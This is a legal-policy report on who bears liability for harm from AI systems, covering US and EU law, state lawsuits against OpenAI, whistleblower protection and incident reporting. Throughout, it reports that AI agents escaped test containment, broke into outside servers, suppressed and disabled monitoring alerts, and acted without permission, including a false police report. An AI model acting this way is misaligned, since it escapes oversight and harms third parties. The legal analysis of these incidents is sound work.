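Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability for what other people post on them. It probably does not protect a developer whose model writes something harmful. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* notes that the section generally concerns information supplied by someone else, while generative systems produce new outputs. A developer could argue that its model merely rearranges text from the internet at a user's request. That argument might work for a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word, but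 "rearranging" is a poor description of what a model does when it designs an attack.

The defence is even less relevant when an agent breaks into a server, because the victim's complaint is about the break-in, not anything the developer published. It may be more useful to a website that hosts weights uploaded by someone else. If the owners of the ruined factories sued the host as well as the developer, the host could argue that the weights were another party's information.

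The First Amendment can limit damages as well as government bans, because having to pay damages for speech also discourages it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. A developer could argue that its model's advice on pathogens is similar to the encyclopedia's content.

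In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Later courts may hold that it is, and would then have to decide how much protection to give it. Plaintiffs can reduce the free-speech problem by challenging design choices, such as weak safeguards, but design is not always easy to separate from output, because a safeguard against dangerous answers works by controlling the model's output.

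### The EU's new product-liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The EU's 27 member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

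The directive also makes these things easier to prove. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. These rules partly address the problem Ramakrishnan identified in American law, because a family without a machine learning expert could still have a realistic claim.

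A company is no less liable to the victim if a criminal also contributed to the damage. It has a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, though member states may limit that defence. A developer whose own tests had revealed the defect could not use this defence.

Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights would normally qualify, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services might not. Courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial. If another business builds an exempt model into a product it sells, that business is liable for defects in the model.

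Neither Hugging Face nor the factories in the open-weights example could claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. Companies would need to rely on the ordinary negligence law of a member state, which varies. For instance, French courts often compensate purely financial loss, while German law restricts such claims.

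A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped those victims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and abandoned it in early 2025, after member states failed to agree.

### The CLAIM Act and proposals to exempt developers

U.S. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents. It had not become law by early December.

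Its value to a victim like Hugging Face would depend on whether it covered financial loss and agents that a company was only testing. If it merely made carelessness easier to prove, it would not solve Hugging Face's main problem.

Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, deals with financial loss directly. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released it in March. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence and strict liability claims for financial harm as well as injury and property damage. The bill would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island, SB 358, which the legislature did not pass in 2025. It would have made the developer pay if an AI system did something that would be a tort for a human, and neither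 the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

Other politicians want to protect developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed civil immunity for developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. According to NBC News, her office argued that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk". The bill, which has not become law, would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It makes some sense to hold a doctor responsible for checking an AI system's diagnosis, but that reasoning does not extend to Hugging Face, which had no opportunity to check anything.

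According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, several states have considered giving some protection from liability to developers or users that follow a recognised risk-management standard. Companies would know what they had to do, and more of them might adopt the standard. Weil objects that nobody yet knows which practices make a frontier model safe, so a company could follow the standard, cause a disaster and owe nothing. The protection would also remove the reason to do more than the standard requires.

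Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests combining safe harbours with no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays victims without anyone having to prove carelessness. If developers paid into the fund according to the risks of their models, a careful company could have some protection from lawsuits while the people its models harmed were still compensated. The fund would need a way to measure those risks, and the companies that know most about them would have a financial reason to understate them.

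## What can attorneys general and consumer regulators do under general law?

As of early December 2026, a US state can sue an AI developer for misleading the public about safety, for an unfair business practice, or for creating a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers or disturbs the public. None of these claims requires a minimum number of casualties or a model above a computing threshold. California made all three claims when it sued OpenAI on November 16. The case is at an early stage, and it is unclear how far laws written for problems like false advertising and polluted rivers can govern how AI models are tested and released.

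### Why enforcers turned to general law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had little recourse under SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in. State officials had said the attack fell below the Act's reporting threshold, and the Act provides only for civil penalties. Under general law, by contrast, a judge can order a company to change how it tests its models.

Bonta had claimed broad powers over AI before. *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) quotes him as saying that "all consumer protection laws apply". When he served a subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, the California Attorney General's Office quoted him as saying that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", during testing as well as after release. No California statute states that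 duty so plainly, and the lawsuit is partly an attempt to get a court to recognise it.

OpenAI could argue that the legislature deliberately kept SB 53 narrow and that a court should not widen it, but that argument is probably weak. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks an unfair-competition claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not permit escapes, even though it does not require a report of every one.

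The Act could still be useful in other disputes. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating the Act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

### Deception, unfairness and public nuisance

The table gives the federal tests for deception and unfairness, which many state laws resemble, and California's test for public nuisance.

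| Claim | What the enforcer must show | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions | Injunction; often refunds and civil penalties under state law |
| Unfairness | Actual or likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh | Same as for deception |
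| Public nuisance | Substantial and unreasonable interference with health, safety or the use of property, affecting a community or a considerable number of people | An order to end the condition, or to pay for ending it |

A deception claim does not require intent to deceive. In California, the attorney general also need not prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. But the statement must be specific enough to be false. Courts usually treat "safety is core to our mission" as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person takes as fact. If a company says its staff constantly monitor every test, however, an investigator can check that claim against the logs.

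A developer might reply that its safety reports contribute to public debate and deserve full First Amendment protection. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Nike's public statements on conditions in its suppliers' factories in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which a state can punish if misleading. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

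A company's practice can be unfair whatever the company said about it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, sue a hotel company whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal customers' card details. The Hugging Face case differs because the developer's own agents did the hacking. Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided a test it knew nothing about. Hacking tests benefit the public by revealing what models can do, but a well-contained test provides nearly the same benefit as a badly contained one. It is less clear that the victims were "consumers", although the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, and people whose data the agents took might also qualify.

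California courts disagree on how to define unfairness. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a connection to a policy in another law.

Public nuisance law originally covered hazards such as blocked roads and foul water, but some courts have extended it to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they, or businesses they had acquired, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million to ten cities and counties.

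### California's suit against OpenAI

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes California's suit against OpenAI as the first that any state has filed over the 2026 cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

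The state also alleges that agents entered other systems, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. None of this has been proved in court, though much of it comes from OpenAI's own reports.

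According to California, OpenAI said it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says its own investigators made the connection on July 20. The difference matters little to the state's case, because in both accounts OpenAI recognised the attack only after it was over.

The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI committed fraud by giving misleading assurances about safety. OpenAI may answer that people choosing a chatbot do not care how the company isolates its research models. That is plausible for someone who wants recipes, but less so for a bank or hospital deciding whether to give an OpenAI agent access to its network. The state also argues that it was unfair to let agents enter other people's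 systems.

The second claim is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its value to society. Reuters reports that California also says OpenAI has interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. The state will need good evidence of this, because a single break-in, however serious, does not normally affect a community. Most of the known victims, including Hugging Face, are individual organisations, and some are abroad.

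Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, and the title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state could still try to use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state would have to prove a violation of SB 53, for example by showing that OpenAI had not followed its published safety framework.

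California is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

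The deception theory could cost OpenAI far more, because a court might count each time the company circulated a misleading statement as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of medical implants, based largely on how much material the company had distributed. Profits will be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. An injunction is therefore probably the most important remedy for the public.

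California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to provide details of all the incidents the company knows about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. Now that the state has sued, it can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. Even if California loses, the case could reveal much more than an SB 53 incident report would.

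OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

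Being singled out is a weak legal defence anyway. If other developers had the same problem, OpenAI could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but the state could answer that the danger was therefore well known. The new safeguards may help OpenAI more, because a judge is less likely to order a company to end a danger it has already ended.

A win on deception would establish that a developer must test its models the way it tells the public it does, but a developer that had promised nothing could still run the same tests. A win on unfairness or nuisance would make it unlawful to test a dangerous model without adequate containment, whatever the company had said and even if the model was never for sale. A trial judge's ruling to that effect would not bind other courts, but a published appellate decision would bind trial courts throughout California.

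### Florida's suit and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack, and its case is mainly about a product OpenAI had released. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair practices and one for public nuisance. Florida alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

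The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) compares specific OpenAI advertisements with evidence about ChatGPT. In one campaign, OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a reliable aid for running a large family farm, including diagnosing problems with crops. Florida says such advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, and cites an international study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. A court could decide this ordinary deception claim without taking any view on frontier AI. The allegations that ChatGPT helped mass shooters are much more relevant to dangerous capabilities.

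Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production. Executives can be liable for deceptive practices they direct or take part in, so the state will need evidence of his own decisions. PPC Land reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and the surrender of profits.

By late September, Florida was also seeking an injunction on OpenAI's frontier development, WFSU reported. That request goes well beyond a case about how ChatGPT was marketed and how it affected users. Judges normally fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved, so false advertising would justify an order to correct the advertisements, and perhaps to add safeguards to ChatGPT, but not an order to stop training new models. To get that order, Florida would have to prove that development itself endangers the public.

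If Florida won on nuisance, the ruling would establish that releasing a model can be unlawful when the model helps users hurt people, even if the company did not want them to. A win on deception alone would establish little about whether releasing a model is lawful. The same would be true of wins on many of the claims that eight other states brought in October, which allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others.

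Other attorneys general are investigating the cyberattacks. A coalition demanded information from OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, wrongly describes the experimental model as one OpenAI had "released".

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. As of early December, the FTC had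 not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC can bring both deception and unfairness cases, but its financial remedies are weaker than those of many states. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the basic statute. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot use its main injunction provision to go straight to federal court to recover consumers' money. The FTC usually settles cases through consent orders, which often last 20 years and carry penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. An order requiring outside audits of Anthropic's tests could therefore have a large effect on Anthropic, but it would bind no other developer and set no judicial precedent.

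The FTC seems unlikely to treat the release of a capable model as unfair just because someone could misuse it. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that could produce fake reviews, but in December 2025 it set that order aside as an undue burden on innovation. A case about false safety claims, or about agents that broke into other companies, would fit its current approach better.

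### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, four non-profits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the companies to halt further development. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose lead plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, relies only on that law and does not claim public nuisance.

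The groups use the companies' own warnings as evidence. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups also cite cases of models acting without permission, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

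The first difficulty for private plaintiffs is standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, they have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which allows them to count staff time diverted to dealing with a practice that threatens their mission, but not time spent preparing the lawsuit. The state's attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

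A judge might also refuse to decide the case because it raises questions of economic policy better left to legislators. This objection is stronger against the non-profits' case than against California's suit, because Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI test its models safely, while the non-profits want to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. A win for the non-profits would establish that frontier development is unfair as long as nobody can reliably control the results, even if the company has never misled anyone or lost control of an agent. Such a win seems unlikely under present law.

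### Does public nuisance have a limit?

Critics object that almost any risky business could be a public nuisance. The Oklahoma Supreme Court took this view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It worried that a manufacturer could otherwise be liable indefinitely for products it had sold and no longer controlled.

California's claim against OpenAI mostly avoids that problem. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off, so the company is more like a factory that leaks chemicals into a river than a drug company whose pills strangers misuse. Florida's claim about violent users is closer to the opioid case. Open weights are the hardest case, because the developer cannot recall them and a court could at most order the developer to pay for defences.

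The objection is stronger for the standard of care. A developer cannot learn from the nuisance statute whether one escape in 10,000 tests is acceptable, and a judge would decide only after the company had run the tests. The injunction would need to be more precise than the statute. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected an order requiring a company to maintain reasonable data security, because it was too vague to enforce. An order to OpenAI might instead require it to keep hacking tests off the internet and to stop testing after an escape until staff had found the cause. Other developers would then have some idea of what a court expected.

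### Would companies say less about safety?

A company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less. Losing a false promise does little harm, since a hospital is better off with no assurance that OpenAI can contain its agents than with an unreliable one. Large developers also cannot stay completely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks.

The risk is greater for admissions. Reuters reported that OpenAI published a policy on September 16 of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, California sued the company, drawing partly on its disclosures. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing, but silence would not defeat a claim of unfairness or nuisance, and outsiders may find the incident anyway, as they did with RubyGems. California judges can consider any relevant circumstances when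 they set penalties, so they could impose lower ones on a company that reported its failures promptly.

The non-profits' suit creates a different incentive, because it uses general warnings about AI as evidence of wrongdoing. Securities law would make it risky for Anthropic to leave a serious danger out of its share-offering documents, but nothing required Altman to write about the end of humanity or Amodei to give a probability. If a court treated such remarks as important evidence of unfair conduct, executives would have good reason to stop making them. California also cites OpenAI's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, but relies on them less, because the events of May and June are much better evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

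## Who is protected when they report or reveal a danger?

As of early December 2026, the law most clearly protects certain employees of frontier developers, who can warn the authorities about catastrophic risks without losing their jobs. The developers have much less protection. California keeps their incident reports out of public records but can still use the reports against them in court. Outside researchers who show that a model's safeguards fail depend mostly on prosecutors and the company that made the model choosing not to act against them.

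### Can a report become evidence against the company?

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot use the Act to demand copies. But the exemption does not make these documents privileged in court, and nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from citing a report in a lawsuit, or a victim from asking a judge to order the developer to hand over its copy.

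California's suit against OpenAI illustrates the risk, because the public complaint cites the number of losses of control that the company allegedly reported to the state. The Act would not have prevented the state from using that number, whether OpenAI gave it in answer to a subpoena or in a filing under SB 53.

| Law | Open to the public? | Can prosecutors see the report? | Can it be evidence against the company? |
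|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, apart from anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Yes, if the state passes on an incident report | Yes; the Act contains no bar |
| EU AI Act | No; authorities must protect confidential information | Possibly, depending on national criminal law | Yes, in the European Commission's own case |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | No | Yes, to investigate or prosecute crimes arising from the incident | No |

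The American cyber-incident law protects companies best. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, and regulators generally may not base an enforcement case on information they obtained only from the report. Anyone with a legal right to the original logs can still obtain them. Mandatory reporting depends on a final rule, but the statute gives voluntary reports the same protection. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would take a similar approach.

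A company cannot refuse to report on the ground that the report might incriminate it. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give testimony that could help convict them, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right. The Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and may inspect how they use their powers. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps company records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally, though prosecutors may not tell the jury that he handed them over.

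An OpenAI engineer could refuse to answer a grand jury's questions if an honest answer might incriminate her. Her employer could probably fire her for not cooperating, and in a civil case a jury could hold her silence against her. EU law gives companies a narrow version of the same right. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's top court held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same limit would probably apply in investigations that could lead to fines under the AI Act.

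### What companies write down

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this privilege to what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and give an engineer's interview to prosecutors. It covers only communications, not the underlying facts, so OpenAI could withhold a lawyer's notes about the agents' internet access but not the logs that recorded it.

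Companies therefore have a reason to route investigations through lawyers and to put less in writing. After a 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give its customers' lawyers a forensic report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for ordinary business reasons. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle such breaches and found in 2023 that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down findings and recommendations. This may help a company in court, but it leaves the engineers who have to prevent the next breach with less written information.

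A developer that gives a privileged document to a government agency usually loses the privilege against private plaintiffs too. SB 53 requires only a short, plain description of an incident, so a developer can comply without handing over its lawyers' analysis, but the state then learns little about why the incident happened.

A developer can also avoid creating evidence by testing less. The usual reply is that ignoring a foreseeable risk is itself negligent, especially if other developers routinely test for it.

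This argument is correct, but it applies only after someone has been hurt, and the victim must show that a reasonable test would have found the danger. It is weaker still for crimes of recklessness, which require awareness of the risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as it is for adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting may work better when combined with safe harbours, which protect people from liability if they meet stated conditions.

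### The aviation model

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally may not use the reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities.

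This scheme mainly protects individuals. Airlines have a separate programme, which is a closer model for an AI developer. The FAA forgoes a civil penalty if the airline reports an inadvertent violation before the agency discovers it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause.

Bommasani and colleagues cite aviation as an example of how confidentiality and limited immunity can encourage reports. They recommend requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily, starting with a narrow list of reportable harms. Agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers that might have the same problem. They also suggest exempting a developer from compulsory reporting if it tests enough before release and publishes a summary. That would reward testing, but it could let a diligent company say nothing about harms its tests missed.

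California's legislature adopted some of this in SB 53, which makes reports confidential, lets members of the public file them, and requires anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. The law provides no immunity and does not guarantee a smaller penalty for a company that comes forward.

### Should prompt reporting earn protection?

If California had promised not to penalise a developer for an accidental loss of control that it reported within 15 days, OpenAI would have had a reason to report when its staff saw agents reaching the internet in May. Officials could then have told other developers to check their own test environments. Anthropic, whose models had already broken into an outside organisation in April, did not check its own until July.

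One argument against a safe harbour is that AI developers have less to lose from a serious mistake than pilots, who may die with their passengers. A developer may gain from a rushed test that harms strangers, and immunity would reduce the legal risk of rushing. Companies might also report trivial events to obtain protection, or describe serious ones as accidents. If the immunity covered private lawsuits, victims would lose their compensation whenever the company that harmed them had reported on time.

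A narrow safe harbour avoids most of these problems. It would waive government penalties for the reported event without limiting victims' claims. It would not cover reckless conduct, late reports, or repeats of a problem that the company had reported but not fixed. OpenAI could then have been protected for the internet access in May, but not for the July attack if it had kept testing without repairing the containment.

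Deciding which evidence to protect is the harder part of the design. A ban on quoting a company's report protects the company very little if a prosecutor can read the report and then subpoena every log it mentions. But a ban on using the logs would let a company keep its most damaging records from being used against it by reporting them first. Protecting the report but not the logs, as the cyber-incident law does, seems a reasonable compromise. The protection would matter even more in a voluntary system, because companies that feared the consequences could stay out. Lau and colleagues describe one such system, in Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act.

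### Which employees does SB 53 protect?

Any employee in California may report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. That rule predates SB 53, which gave employees of frontier developers more to report, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's own safety framework.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", even if the danger they report involves no violation of law. For such a report, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

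The developer may not retaliate for such reports or forbid them by contract. Contracts were an obstacle before. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

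Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any who are accused. All frontier developers must remind covered employees of their rights. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts this requirement among the law's strengths. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

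In the pathogen example, a biologist on the developer's safety team could therefore tell the attorney general about the test result, even though the company has no critical safety incident to report. An independent contractor who ran the same test would probably have no protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this a serious gap because developers often use contractors to look for dangerous capabilities. The definition of a covered employee is also unclear, and might include everyone who works on information security or only a few people on the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

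Another problem is the threshold for catastrophic risk, which excludes a danger to 49 people and any cyberattack that a human directs, whatever its size. LawAI worries that employees who cannot estimate the likely deaths will keep quiet. For example, an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn the attorney general in late May that agents were reaching the internet would have had to guess whether a court would later find her fears reasonable enough. Nobody had been hurt, the company had probably broken no law, and the obvious danger was a break-in, not a billion-dollar loss.

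LawAI identifies several other weaknesses:

- The Act does not expressly protect telling the press or the public, even in an emergency.
- "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress.
- The Act does not require the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.
- The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages.
- If the company has broken no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on the warning.

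New York's general labour law is broader in some respects. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger does not threaten dozens of people.

### Whistleblowers in Europe and in Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. A whistleblower can go straight to the authorities, who must normally keep her identity confidential. She can go public if they take no appropriate action by the deadline, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

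But the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act may not cover the model that could help make a pathogen if it has not been released, so an employee in Europe who sees the danger might have no breach to report.

No general US federal statute protects private-sector employees who warn about AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to members of Congress, among others. Workers who won their case could get their jobs back with double back pay, and their contracts could not waive these rights or send the dispute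 to private arbitration first.

The engineer in the May example would have a much better claim under this bill, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal courts have applied the same wording to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Delaware Democrat Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.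 The sponsors will have to start again if neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment becomes law by January 3.

Twenty House Democrats questioned OpenAI about fired safety researchers and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, and Sayidali (2026) argue that the firings expose the risk of relying on self-policing.

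Retaliation can be hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof was designed for disputes like this, but the concerns she reportedly raised were probably not about catastrophic risk. She might therefore have to rely on the older law and show that she had reported a violation.

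### Outside researchers

People outside an AI company who find dangers in its models have no employer to retaliate against them, but they may face prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Research qualifies if its sole purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, the researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm, and the results are used mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet is not acting in good faith. Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, the former official who doubts that the hacking statute fits AI agents, helped develop the department's approach.

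The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also may not cover some dangerous AI outputs. A bug that exposes passwords is plainly a security flaw, but a chatbot's explanation of how to grow a pathogen may not count as one, even though it is more dangerous.

Companies' terms of service are a more common obstacle. They often forbid users to bypass safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. A developer could let universities or another independent body vet applicants to screen out criminals posing as researchers.

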